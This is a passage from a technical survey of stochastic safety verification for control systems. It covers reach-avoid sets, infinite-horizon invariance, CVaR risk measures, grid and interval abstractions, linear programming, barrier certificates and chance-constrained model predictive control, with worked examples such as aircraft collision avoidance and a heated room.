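Ding and colleagues chose the pessimistic order, in which the opponent moves second, because they wanted guarantees that hold against any opponent. This order also simplifies the controller, because neither side needs to randomise. When neither side sees the other's move, the best strategies generally involve randomisation, as in rock-paper-scissors. When the opponent moves second, both sides have optimal deterministic strategies, provided that their input sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with the inputs. The probabilities may still jump as the state changes, which allows for systems that switch modes at a threshold.

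The main application in the 2013 paper is avoiding a collision between two aircraft flying at six nautical miles a minute. Each can fly straight or turn left or right at one degree per second. The controller steers one aircraft, the opponent steers the other, and random wind affects both. A run fails if they come within five nautical miles of each other during ten steps of 15 seconds. The paper computes the worst-case probability of failure for each relative position and heading. Outside the region where this probability is at least 1%, the controlled aircraft can keep its distance with a probability above 99% whatever the other pilot does. Its best policy is to fly straight while the other aircraft is far away and to turn as the other aircraft approaches that region.

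In the 2011 paper, Kamgarpour and colleagues consider a four-rotor helicopter that has one second to take up a hovering position over a moving ground vehicle. The vehicle tries to escape and can accelerate at up to 0.4 m/s² in each horizontal direction. They split the problem into two independent calculations, one for each direction, and map the states from which the helicopter succeeds in that direction with probability at least 80%. To hover over the vehicle, the helicopter must be within its target range in both directions at once, which can be considerably less likely.

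### Diffusions

The same questions arise in continuous time, where the usual model of a noisy system is a *diffusion*:

dX = f(X, u) dt + σ(X, u) dW.

The term with f is the steady drift, W is Brownian motion, and σ sets the strength of the noise. In *On a Problem of Stochastic Reach-Avoid Set Characterization* (2011), Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros sought the starting states from which some control gives X a probability greater than p of reaching a target set K before time T without first entering a forbidden set B. They also treated a version in which X must be in K at time T.

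Let V(t, x) be the best probability of success from state x at time t. The reach-avoid set is then the region where V exceeds p, just as in discrete time. A partial differential equation replaces the recursion:

sup over u of [ ∂V/∂t + f · ∇V + ½ tr(σσᵀ∇²V) ] = 0 outside K and B,

with V = 1 on K, V = 0 on B, and V = 0 everywhere outside K at time T. The bracket is the expected rate of change of V along a run. Under the best control this rate is zero, which is the continuous counterpart of setting V_k equal to the best average of V_{k+1}. Because V jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target when time runs out, it cannot satisfy the equation in the ordinary sense everywhere. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues therefore use a weaker notion, the viscosity solution, and assume that the noise acts in every direction and that the sets have no infinitely sharp points.

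Their example is a swimmer who tries to reach an island before a river carries him over a waterfall. In one case he swims at 0.6 m/s against a current of 1 m/s. His best direction at any moment is the one in which V rises fastest.

### Staying inside for ever

For an infinite horizon, the recursion needs no new formula, only more steps. Let G_k(s) be the best probability of staying in A for k steps. It starts from G_0 = 1_A and follows

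G_{k+1}(s) = 1_A(s) × sup over u of E[ G_k(s′) ].

G_k never increases with k, so it has a limit G. Under a compactness condition like the one for finite horizons, G is the maximum probability of staying in A forever, a rule that does not change over time achieves it, and G satisfies the same equation with G on both sides. The equation alone does not determine G, because the zero function also satisfies it. G is the largest solution that never exceeds 1.

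In many systems G is zero. From the centre of the three-state machine, the best safety probability falls below one half after 51 steps and continues towards zero. A theorem identifies the exceptions. Suppose A is compact, the next state is a continuous function of the present state and the disturbance, and the disturbances are independent with the same distribution at every step. Then some state in A has a positive chance of staying in A for ever if and only if A contains a nonempty subset S where the system, once inside, stays for ever with probability one.

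In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), Wu, Ong and Xue credit this result to a 2014 paper by Ilya Tkachev and Alessandro Abate, who stated it for a general class of Markov processes. The 2026 paper gives a new proof for systems without a free input, where any controller is already part of the dynamics.

One direction is immediate, since a system that starts in S stays in A. For the other, let G(s) be the chance of staying in A for ever from s, and suppose that it is positive somewhere. The argument then runs as follows:

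1. G reaches a maximum m somewhere in A. This requires compactness and continuity. Without them, G might approach m along a sequence of states and never attain it.
2. Let S be the set of states where G equals m. From any state in S, the average of G over the possible next states is also m, with states outside A counting as zero.
3. No next state has a value above m, so the average can equal m only if the next state has the value m with probability one. The next state is therefore in S.
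4. The same holds at every later step, so the system never leaves S. Its chance of staying in A from there is one, and m = 1.

The highest probability of staying in A forever, over all starting states, is therefore either zero or one. A state outside S can still have a probability in between. That probability is at least the probability of reaching S before leaving A, and computing this lower bound is a reach-avoid problem with S as the target.

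Compactness is essential, as a random walk on the whole numbers shows. The walk goes up by one with probability 0.6 and down by one with probability 0.4, and the permitted positions are 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. From position 1, the chance of never reaching zero is one third, and it approaches one for higher starting positions. Yet the walk can leave any set of permitted positions, because it can always step down from the lowest position in the set.

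*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2020) gives a corresponding theorem for systems with a controller, where S becomes a set in which some input keeps the state with probability one. The theorem as printed does not require A to be compact, and the walk is a counterexample to it. If A and the set of inputs are compact and the dynamics are continuous, the four steps above also work for the best achievable probability.

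"With probability one" is slightly weaker than "whatever the disturbance". If an engineer allows for every disturbance between −2 and 2 when only −1 and 1 ever occur, a set may be safe with probability one and still fail her worst-case test. Wu and colleagues ruled out this discrepancy by assuming *full support*, which means that the disturbance lies in a known compact set D and every neighbourhood of every point in D has positive probability. If the system stays in S with probability one, S is then a robust invariant set. If some disturbance in D led out of S, all sufficiently similar disturbances would too, because S is closed and the dynamics are continuous. Together they would have positive probability, so the system would not stay in S with probability one.

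The stronger version is useful because an engineer can look for a robust invariant set knowing only the dynamics and the range of the disturbance. If none exists, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every state, for any disturbance distribution with full support on that range.

In the heated room, raising the cut-off of the Gaussian disturbance from 0.25 to 0.3 °C empties Bertsekas's set R\*, so the best chance of staying within the limits forever drops from one to zero at every permitted temperature. A run of disturbances near the upper bound that is long enough to push the temperature outside the limits is very unlikely within ten hours but certain eventually.

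The chance is also zero with the original, unbounded Gaussian disturbance, so the infinite-horizon version of S\*(ε) is empty for every ε below 1. The same holds for any system in which Gaussian noise can push the state out of a bounded constraint set from anywhere inside it. If the disturbance instead multiplies the state, as in x(k+1) = (0.5 + w(k)) × x(k), a state that starts at exactly zero stays at zero forever.

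A small robust set can make a much larger region safe. In one of the test systems of Wu and colleagues, the constraint set is a six-dimensional ball of radius 1, and each step changes every coordinate from x to 0.5x + 1.2dx². The disturbance d lies between -1 and 1 but has a standard deviation of only 0.02. The robust invariant set requires every coordinate to be at most 5/12 in absolute value, and it covers about 6.5% of the ball. However, if one coordinate starts at 1 and the others at 0, two typical steps reduce it to about 0.25, which is inside the robust set, and leaving the ball on the first step would take a disturbance of more than 20 standard deviations.

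### Sets that keep their own trajectories

From any state in S\*(ε), some policy keeps the run in A with probability at least 1 − ε, but the run may leave S\*(ε). Gao and colleagues defined a type of set that requires the run to stay in the set where it starts. A set Q is an N-step *probabilistic controlled invariant set* (PCIS) at risk level ε if, from every state in Q, some policy keeps the state in Q for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Their paper uses ε for the required probability, which is 1 − ε here.

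In the three-state machine, S\*(0.05) for three steps contains only the centre, from which the best chance of avoiding failure is 0.9715. The hard input keeps the machine at the centre with probability 0.95 per step, and the gentle input with probability 0.9, so the best chance of staying there for all three steps is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. The set {centre} is therefore not a PCIS at a required probability of 0.95. The gentle input is better when the edge is permitted, but the hard input is better when moving to the edge counts as leaving.

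To find the largest PCIS inside A, Gao and colleagues apply the recursion repeatedly:

P_0 = A

P_{i+1} = { s in P_i : the best probability of staying in P_i for N steps is at least 1 − ε }.

The first pass gives S\*(ε). The next pass uses S\*(ε) as the constraint set and removes the states that are no longer safe enough. This repeats with each new set until a pass removes nothing. The results for the machine over three steps are as follows.

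| Required probability | Start | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | centre, edge | centre | empty |
| 0.85 | centre, edge | centre | centre |
| 0.80 | centre, edge | centre, edge | centre, edge |

At probability 0.95, the machine's only PCIS is the empty set, although S\*(0.05) contains the centre. At 0.85 the largest PCIS is {centre}, and at 0.80 it is all of A. A largest PCIS always exists for a given horizon and probability, because the union of two such sets is also a PCIS. Every PCIS Q inside A is a subset of S\*(ε) for the same horizon, since a run that stays in Q stays in A.

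Q is smaller than S\*(ε), but its guarantee can be renewed. A state that starts in Q is still in Q after N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, and the same guarantee then holds for the next N steps. Over 2N steps, the probability is at least (1 − ε)². With S\*(ε), a successful run can end in a state from which the next N steps are far riskier.

With finitely many states, the iteration takes at most as many passes as there are states, and each pass solves a linear programme. With continuous states, Gao and colleagues use a grid and bound the resulting error. In their two-dimensional example, with a horizon of five steps and a required probability of 0.8, the iteration stopped after eight passes. The set it produced is an estimate without a guarantee, because they ignored the error bound there. They considered one constant in the bound small, the one that limits how steeply the probability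 density changes. For their Gaussian disturbance, with standard deviation 1/30 in each direction, that constant is about 2,600.

An infinite-horizon PCIS is a set in which a controller can keep the state forever with the required probability. For finitely many states, the same iteration works with the limit G in place of the N-step probability. Gao and colleagues tried it on a robot in a four-by-four grid of cells with obstacles. The robot can face in four directions, and a forward command moves it straight ahead with probability 0.8 and off to one side otherwise. One cell is absorbing, meaning the robot stays there once it arrives, and this provides the kind of subset the infinite-horizon theorem requires. At a required probability of 0.9, two combinations of cell and direction were below the threshold in the first pass, and the iteration stopped after the second pass.

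In continuous spaces, G is generally too hard to compute, and the grid error grows with the horizon. Gao and colleagues instead compute a robust controlled invariant set, then add every state from which some input reaches it in one step with probability at least 1 − ε. The combined set is an infinite-horizon PCIS because a run that reaches the robust set can stay there. It is usually not the largest one, since it leaves out states that need two or more steps to reach the robust set.

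### How bad a violation is

Every safe set so far is defined by counting each run as either a success or a failure. Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues (2019), in *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, object that this hides the rare disasters that matter most, since a storm pond that overflows by an inch counts the same as one that floods a neighbourhood. The distinction is most important when small violations are unavoidable or the dangerous limit isn't known exactly. Worst-case methods account for disasters, but they assume every storm is the worst possible one.

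Their alternative is a measure from finance, *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which is roughly the average of the worst outcomes. For a loss Z and a tail share α between 0 and 1,

CVaR_α(Z) = min over t of { t + E[ max(Z − t, 0) ] / α }.

If Z has a continuous distribution, this is the mean of Z over the worst fraction α of cases. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

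The loss that Chapman and colleagues use is the worst moment of the run. A function g measures how far a state is from the limit, negative inside A and positive beyond it. For a pond that overflows at five feet, g is the water level minus five. Their *risk-sensitive safe set* contains the starting states from which some policy achieves

CVaR_α( max over k of g(x(k)) ) ≤ r,

where r is the largest acceptable value.

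S\*(ε) is the special case in which g is +½ outside A and −½ inside it, α = 1, and r = ε − ½. The average of the worst g is then the probability of leaving A minus ½, so the condition requires that probability to be at most ε.

If g is a true distance and r = 0, the risk-sensitive set is a subset of S\*(α), provided that reaching the limit exactly is permitted. When the average over the worst α of cases is at most zero, those cases cannot all be violations, so the probability of a violation is at most α. Chapman and colleagues count reaching the limit exactly as a violation, but it contributes zero to the average, so a pond that always rises to exactly five feet would pass the test. Under their definition, the inclusion holds if r is slightly below zero.

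The subset can be much smaller, because it also depends on the size of the violations. Suppose that a pond overflows in 1% of runs and peaks half a foot below the rim in the rest. With α = 0.05, the worst cases are the 1% that overflow and another 4% at half a foot below. If the overflow is h feet, their average is

(0.01 × h − 0.04 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.2h − 0.4.

An overflow of up to two feet is acceptable and one of three feet is not, although the starting state belongs to S\*(0.05) in both cases. Unused space in the pond during ordinary storms also offsets part of the flood, which is a weakness of the measure. An engineer can avoid this by setting g to zero everywhere inside A, but must then choose r above zero to accept any violations.

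The average of the worst cases over a whole run does not split into averages over single steps, so CVaR needs more than a new formula in the recursion. One exact method, which follows from the definition of CVaR, fixes t and uses dynamic programming to minimise the expected value of max(Z − t, 0), with the highest g so far added to the state. The engineer repeats this for different values of t and keeps the best result. Chapman and colleagues instead add the current tail share to the state and replace the maximum over time with a sum of exponentials, βe^{m·g(x)}. The set defined by this sum lies inside the risk-sensitive set, and the gap narrows as m increases.

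Samuelson and Yang (2018), in *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, apply CVaR to each step separately. Their loss is the distance from the next state to A, which is zero inside A, and its CVaR must not exceed a tolerance δ. Among the policies that satisfy this at every step, they look for the one with the lowest expected cost, a goal that the original safe-set recursion does not address. With α again as the tail share, the recursion is

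v_k(x) = inf over u and z of { c(x, u) + E[ v_{k+1}(x′) ] }, subject to z + E[ max(dist(x′, A) − z, 0) ] / α ≤ δ,

where c is the cost of one step. The number z plays the role of t in the definition of CVaR, so the controller chooses it together with the input. The states from which some policy can meet all the constraints form the *risk-constrained safe set*.

The controller evaluates each constraint using the state it has reached. If it evaluated them all at the start, a plan could satisfy them then but violate them when rechecked halfway through. Re-evaluating them makes the condition strict, because the constraint must be achievable from every state the system might reach. In the room with Gaussian disturbances, the temperature has a tiny chance of reaching 40 °C after one step, and from there no heater setting brings the next temperature close to the range. The risk-constrained safe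 set is therefore empty for a small tolerance and two or more steps, although S\*(ε) is not.

A nonempty risk-constrained set still gives a bound on probability. At each step, the next state is within δ of A with probability at least 1 − α, whatever has happened before. A run that starts in A therefore stays within δ of A for N steps with probability at least (1 − α)ᴺ. This means the risk-constrained states in A belong to the maximal probabilistic safe set for a slightly larger constraint set, at risk level 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. For α = 0.01 and 60 steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 55%, the same as for a stagewise chance constraint of 99% with independent steps.

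## Approximating the set when exact computation is too expensive, from 2010

The recursion for S\*(ε) needs a value for every state, and a continuous system has infinitely many states. On a grid, the computation and memory required depend mainly on the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, a two-dimensional grid has 10,000 points. A drone's position and velocity require six dimensions, which gives 10¹² points. Storing one number for each of them takes about eight terabytes, and the recursion must also average over the possible next points for every point, input and time step.

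Researchers therefore approximate the set. An *inner approximation* lies inside S\*(ε), so it may leave out some safe states but includes none that are too risky. An *outer approximation* contains S\*(ε), so no controller can make a state outside it safe enough, but states inside it may still be too risky. An approximation with neither property is only an estimate of S\*(ε).

### A finite chain with an error bound

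The most direct approach replaces the system with a finite Markov chain, called a *finite abstraction*. Abate, Katoen and colleagues (2011), in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, gave a construction for systems without a free input:

1. Divide the constraint set A into cells and choose a representative point in each.
2. For each pair of cells, compute the probability that the system moves from the representative point of one cell into the other in one step.
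3. Assign the remaining probability to a single "outside" state that the chain never leaves.

Standard software for finite chains can then compute the probability of staying safe for N steps. It differs from the true probability by at most

N × K × δ,

where δ is the diameter of the largest cell and K limits how fast the safety probability can change from one state to the next. For a system with one mode, K = λ × h. Here λ is the length, area or volume of A, and h limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes as the present state moves.

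The error grows by at most Kδ per step. If the values for step k + 1 are wrong by at most e, the value at a representative point for step k is also wrong by at most e, because averaging cannot enlarge the error. The true value elsewhere in the cell differs from the true value at that point by at most Kδ, so the error there is at most e + Kδ.

In the heated room with its two heater settings, h is about 3.97 and λ is 4.5, so K is about 17.8 per degree. This bound still holds when the controller picks the better setting, because the larger of two functions that each change by at most K per degree also changes by at most K per degree. Keeping the error below 0.01 over 60 steps then requires about 480,000 cells for a single temperature. With cells of 0.1 °C, the error bound is 107, which is useless for a probability. A sharper calculation for Gaussian noise reduces K to 1.6 and the number of cells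 to about 43,000, so much of the original cell count comes from the loose bound.

If the error is known to be at most e, keeping only the cells with a computed probability of at least 1 − ε + e gives an inner approximation. For ε = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the threshold is 0.96. Every state in the kept cells then has a true probability of at least 0.95, and every state with a true probability of at least 0.97 is included. Abate and colleagues warn that the states with true probabilities between 0.95 and 0.97 can fill a large region if the probability is nearly flat there. Without the margin e, the result is neither an inner nor an outer approximation.

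### Intervals and adaptive grids

A second kind of abstraction records, for each pair of cells, the lowest and highest probability of moving from the first cell to the second, over all starting points in the first. This gives an *interval Markov chain*, or an *interval Markov decision process* if there are inputs to choose from. The recursion then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit the intervals and add up to one, so it needs no separate error term.

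Finding them only requires sorting the next cells by danger. Suppose that from some cell the next state is

- in a cell with no further risk, with probability 0.6 to 0.8,
- in a cell with a 10% risk of later failure, with probability 0.1 to 0.3,
- outside A, with probability 0.02 to 0.1.

The three minimum probabilities add up to 0.72, which leaves 0.28 to distribute. In the worst case, as much of this as possible goes to the most dangerous outcomes, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the risk of failure is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13. In the best case, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.18 and 0.02, and the risk is 0.038. The true risk from every point in the cell lies between these two values.

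If the system has control inputs, the controller picks the input with the lowest worst-case risk. The cells whose final worst-case risk is at most ε form an inner approximation of S\*(ε). Repeating the calculation with the best case throughout gives an outer approximation. Laurenti and Lahijanian proved that the worst-case risk converges to the true minimum as the cells shrink. For an error of at most e, their proof uses about (lNL/e)ⁿ cells, where n is the number of dimensions, l is the side length of A, and L bounds how fast the transition probabilities change.

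Since n is an exponent, it is best to use small cells only where they help. The tool *FAUST²* (2014) can build a uniform grid from one constant for the whole space, or use local constants and make the cells smaller where the local error is higher. *StocHy* (2019) starts with a coarse grid, computes an error for each cell and splits the cells with the largest errors until the overall error meets a target. For interval chains, *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) chooses cells according to the specification being checked. Its algorithm separates states that are certainly safe enough from those that certainly are not and those that remain undecided. It then refines selected regions to settle the undecided states, and checks again.

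Adaptive grids delay the growth in the number of cells but do not remove it. Vinod and Oishi tested StocHy's interval method on a system without inputs in which each coordinate shrinks by a fifth per step and receives Gaussian noise. The lower bounds were useful in two dimensions but trivial in three or more. In four or more dimensions, grids with a spacing of 0.15 or 0.2 required too much computation, even though each coordinate only had to stay between −1 and 1.

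*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) introduces a more expressive abstraction that gives tighter results by working with clusters of cells, but it still names state explosion as a limit on existing methods. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) describes a consensus that a sufficiently accurate abstraction is often infeasibly large. Abstraction also requires an accurate model of the system, as *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out.

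### Linear programmes that bound the set from outside

An engineer can also solve for the whole safety function at once instead of dividing the space into cells. The recursion takes a maximum over inputs, which a linear programme can find by minimising an upper bound. For example, from the edge of the three-state machine with one step to go, the two inputs succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.85. The smallest V that satisfies both V ≥ 0.8 and V ≥ 0.85 is 0.85, the larger of the two probabilities.

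Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, write the whole recursion this way. They minimise a weighted total of V_k(s) over all states in A and all steps before the last, subject to

V_N(s) = 1 for every s in A,

V_k(s) ≥ E[ V_{k+1}(s′) ] for every s in A, every input and every k < N,

where next states outside A count as zero. They prove that no function satisfying these constraints is below the true maximal safety probability at any state. The minimum equals the true value, except possibly on a set of states with no weight in the total.

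This programme has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. To reduce the number of unknowns, the engineer can write each V_k as a weighted sum of fixed *basis functions*, such as Gaussian bumps, and optimise the weights. If the constraints still hold everywhere, V_0 is at least the true probability, so the states with V_0 ≥ 1 − ε form an outer approximation of the safe set. This approximation can be very loose, because setting every V_k to 1 on A also satisfies the constraints.

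In practice, programmes of this kind enforce the constraints only at sampled states and inputs. V_0 can then fall below the true probability, and the resulting set is neither an inner nor an outer approximation. The scenario approach of Campi and colleagues still gives a weaker guarantee. With 225 weights, their formula requires about 47,800 independent samples to establish, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, that the constraint fails for at most 1% of state-input pairs. This guarantee does not limit the size of the error where the constraint fails.

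Schmid and Lygeros tried the method on a robot that has to reach one corner of a 50-metre-square room without hitting a wall. At each step the robot turns, with some error, and then drives three metres. The linear programme with 15 × 15 basis functions generally gave higher success probabilities than a grid. Linear programming was also slower. For 20 time steps, a 100 × 100 grid took 90 seconds and a programme with 20 × 20 basis functions took 5,355 seconds. Much of the difference arose because the grid version computed the transition probabilities once and stored them, while the linear programme drew new samples at every step. Schmid and Lygeros conclude that linear programming is no more efficient than the classical recursion but allows different kinds of analysis.

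The method has an advantage in higher dimensions, where a full grid does not fit in memory. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (2014) reports solving a trajectory planning problem for a nonlinear system with six state dimensions and two inputs. At the time, its authors knew of no other solved stochastic reach-avoid problem with eight continuous dimensions in total. They too sampled the constraints, and had no systematic way to choose the parameters of the basis functions.

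### Average rewards and the infinite horizon

*Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (Omidi, Petrik and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear programme for the infinite horizon, on a model with finitely many states and inputs. The system earns a reward of 1 for each step inside the constraint set, and once it leaves, it stays outside and earns nothing. The long-run average reward of a run is therefore 1 if the run stays inside forever and 0 if it ever leaves, so the expected value of this average is the probability of staying inside forever.

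The *gain* g(s) is the highest expected average reward from state s. In the finite model with an infinite horizon, S\*(ε) is exactly the set of states with g(s) ≥ 1 − ε. This set is not generally a probabilistic controlled invariant set.

The programme minimises a weighted sum of g(s) subject to two constraints for each state and input:

g(s) ≥ E[ g(s′) ]

g(s) + h(s) ≥ r(s) + E[ h(s′) ].

Here r(s) is the reward and h is an auxiliary function called the *bias*. The first constraint alone allows g = 0 everywhere, the same false solution as in the infinite-horizon recursion. The second constraint rules out g = 0 wherever the system can stay inside forever. If g were 0 there, h would have to fall by at least 1 per step on average for as long as the system stayed inside, and it cannot fall forever because it takes only finitely many values.

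The result is exact for the finite model, but Omidi and colleagues built that model from continuous systems without bounding the error. For a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets, they used a grid of 161 × 161 states and 81 inputs. They estimated each set of transition probabilities from 100 simulations and moved every simulated next state to the nearest grid point. An outcome with 1% probability is absent from 100 simulations 37% of the time, yet a 1% risk of failure at every step makes failure certain in the long run.

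A second problem is that rounding can make the model miss a slow drift towards a limit. A point moving at 0.125 units per second travels 0.0125 units in one time step, a third of the grid spacing, so the model leaves its position unchanged. The computed set is therefore neither an inner nor an outer approximation of the continuous system's safe set. Omidi and colleagues also cut off the Gaussian disturbance, at ±1 for the double integrator, because unbounded noise would leave the infinite-horizon set empty.

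### Polytopes for linear systems

For some systems, the shape of the set makes a grid unnecessary. Vinod and Oishi found conditions, including log-concave noise, under which S\*(ε) is convex for linear systems. A function is log-concave if its logarithm is concave. The recursion averages over the disturbance, maximises over a convex set of inputs and multiplies by the indicator of a convex set, and each of these operations preserves log-concavity. S\*(ε) is therefore convex, because the points where a log-concave function exceeds a given level form a convex set.

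If an engineer finds several points in a convex set, the polytope with those points as corners lies entirely within it. To find suitable points cheaply, Vinod and Oishi replace the feedback policy with an *open-loop* sequence of inputs fixed at the start. No such sequence is safer than the best feedback policy, so a state that passes the test with one belongs to S\*(ε). For closed, bounded constraint sets, the algorithm has three steps:

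1. Find an anchor point from which some input sequence is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If there is none, return the empty set.
2. From the anchor, search along each of several chosen directions for the farthest point from which some sequence is still safe enough.
3. Return the polytope spanned by these points.

The search along each direction is a convex optimisation problem, and the searches can run in parallel. The polytope is an inner approximation for any choice of directions, even if the engineer stops the calculation early.

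The probability that a Gaussian trajectory stays within the limits has no simple formula, so Vinod and Oishi usually bound it with Boole's inequality. The bound never overestimates this probability, and adding a piecewise linear approximation turns each search into a linear programme. They also estimated the probability by numerical integration, which usually gave larger sets but introduced integration error. In a four-dimensional spacecraft docking problem, the Boole version took 9 seconds, the integration version 722 seconds and an earlier grid-based method 8,370 seconds.

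Their largest example is a 40-dimensional chain of integrators in which every coordinate must stay within ±10 for four steps and end within ±8 at the fifth. The calculation took 12 to 15 minutes on a laptop for each safety level, but it used only eight directions and mapped only a two-dimensional slice of the set, with the other 38 coordinates starting at zero. In a two-dimensional version with ten steps, the ordinary recursion on a grid took 6 seconds and the polytope method took 10.

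Once two sets are available, approximating the sets for safety levels between them takes little extra computation. Vinod and Oishi proved that a weighted sum of the two sets lies inside the set for any intermediate level. For level 0.85, each point of the new set is a weighted average of one point from the 0.6 set and one from the 0.9 set, with weights of about 0.14 and 0.86. Computing the new set in 40 dimensions took 0.013 seconds.

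The method has two main weaknesses. The first is that Boole's inequality is conservative over long horizons. For a vehicle following a curved path for 50 steps, the computed safety probabilities at the corners of the polytope were on average 0.13 lower than simulations showed. The second, more serious weakness is that an open-loop controller cannot correct for disturbances as they happen. In the heated room, the effects of 60 disturbances add up to a standard deviation of about 1.25 °C by the end of the ten hours. Even a heater with freely adjustable power, following the best timetable, would leave the room outside its 4.5-degree range at the last step in about 7% of runs. The open-loop approximation of S\*(0.05) is therefore empty, although a thermostat that responds to the temperature easily keeps the risk below 5% when the room starts in the middle of its range.

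### Barrier certificates

Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas developed a method that follows neither the states nor the probabilities through time, in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007). A *stochastic barrier certificate* is a function B that measures danger. For a system with a fixed policy, B has to meet four conditions:

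- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
- B is at most η at every permitted starting state.
- From any state in A, the expected value of B rises by at most c in one step.

These conditions limit the risk over N steps. Stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, and keep B at its value there. B starts at or below η and rises by at most c per step on average, so its expected value after N steps is at most η + cN. At that time B is at least 1 in every failed run and at least 0 in every other run, so its expected value is at least the probability of failure. Therefore

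P(failure within N steps) ≤ η + cN.

With η = 0.01, c = 0.001 and N = 60, the risk is at most 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.07, so all the permitted starting states belong to S\*(0.07). More generally, the states in A with B(s) ≤ ε − cN form an inner approximation of S\*(ε), because the controller can use the policy used to test B.

The bound weakens steadily with time, from 0.13 for 120 steps to 1 for 990 steps in this example. If c = 0, the bound holds for an infinite horizon, but no useful barrier of this kind exists for a system that is certain to leave A eventually. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) attributes the extension to finite horizons to the difficulty of guaranteeing safety forever.

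The region where the conditions on B apply can affect the bound as much as the choice of B. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-dimensional oscillator that starts within 0.1 of the centre of a disc of radius 1 and has to stay in the disc forever. Simulations put the probability that it does at 1. Requiring that the expected value of B not rise anywhere in the plane gave a best lower bound of about 0.0000002. Applying that condition only inside the disc, and the other conditions only on a larger disc containing every state reachable in one step, gave 0.9465. Both searches used polynomials of degree 8.

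Engineers usually find B by choosing a family of functions, such as polynomials or neural networks, and minimising η + cN over that family. If the dynamics are polynomial and the noise enters linearly, a convex programme can search for polynomials that are sums of squares and therefore never negative. The search is harder when the policy is also unknown, because c then depends on both B and the policy. Algorithms often alternate between the two, holding one fixed while improving the other.

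### How tight the bounds are

Laurenti and Lahijanian showed that barriers and abstractions bound the same recursion for the probability of failure. An interval abstraction replaces the failure probability with a function that is constant on each cell and at least as high as the worst value there. A barrier method replaces the last step's values, 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, with a function B that is at least as high everywhere. Averaging preserves the inequality, so the bound remains valid at every earlier step. The barrier method avoids computing those averages at every state by adding a constant c per step, where c bounds the expected increase in B over one step.

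The benchmark is a random walk on a line. Each step adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the position, which has to stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps. The walk starts within 0.25 of zero, and each method gives a lower bound on the safety probability from the worst starting point in that range.

| Method | Guaranteed probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Barrier: 1 outside the limits, 0 inside | 0 |
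| Barrier: polynomial of degree 2 | 0.001 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 4 | 0.8275 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 8 | 0.8379 |
| Barrier: polynomial of degree 16 | 0.8386 |
| Barrier: neural network | 0.802 |
| Interval abstraction, cells of 0.1 | 0.751 |
| Interval abstraction, cells of 0.02 | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

The first barrier fails because a walk at the edge leaves the safe set with probability one half. This makes c = 0.5, and the method adds 0.5 to the bound for each of the ten steps, even though most runs never come near the edge.

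A quadratic barrier can give a better bound than the search found for degree 2. The barrier B(x) = x² satisfies all the conditions, with η = 0.25² = 0.0625. Its expected value rises at each step by the variance of the noise, 0.01. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625, so the safety probability is at least 0.8375, almost as good as the bound for degree 16.

Raising the barrier's degree helps little because c is the same at every position of the walk. Laurenti and Lahijanian found that bounds from barriers with a constant c generally do not converge to the true probability, whereas bounds from interval abstractions do. At a risk level of 0.05, the abstraction with 100 cells certifies the whole starting interval, but none of the barriers in the table does.

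In six dimensions, a grid with 100 cells per dimension has 10¹² cells, while a polynomial of degree 8 has 3,003 coefficients. Finding those coefficients still takes a lot of computation, and proving that a neural network is a valid barrier also becomes exponentially harder with dimension. Barriers can also show that a state is outside a safe set. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives conditions for upper bounds on the safety probability over a finite horizon. If the bound for a controller π is below 1 − ε, the state is outside S^π(ε), but it may still be in S\*(ε).

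## Chance constraints in model predictive control, 1999 to 2026

A map of S\*(ε) covers every starting state, including many that the system never visits. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids the map by planning only from the state the system is in now. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Measure the state.
2. Predict the next several steps with a model, and find the cheapest inputs for which the predictions satisfy the constraints.
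3. Apply the first of these inputs.
4. Measure again at the next time step and make a new plan.

The predictions are never exact. If the errors are symmetric, a plan that runs along a limit will cross it about half of the time. In 1999 Schwarm and Nikolaou, in *Chance Constrained Model Predictive Control*, replaced the limit on each predicted output y with a chance constraint:

P( y(k+i) ≤ y_max ) ≥ α for each predicted step i.

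They assumed that the uncertainty lay in the model's coefficients, which an engineer estimates from plant data, and that these were normally distributed. The constraint is then equivalent to a deterministic one. For α = 0.99, the mean prediction plus 2.33 standard deviations must not exceed y_max. The standard deviation depends on the planned inputs, but the optimisation problem remains convex, so standard software can solve it reliably.

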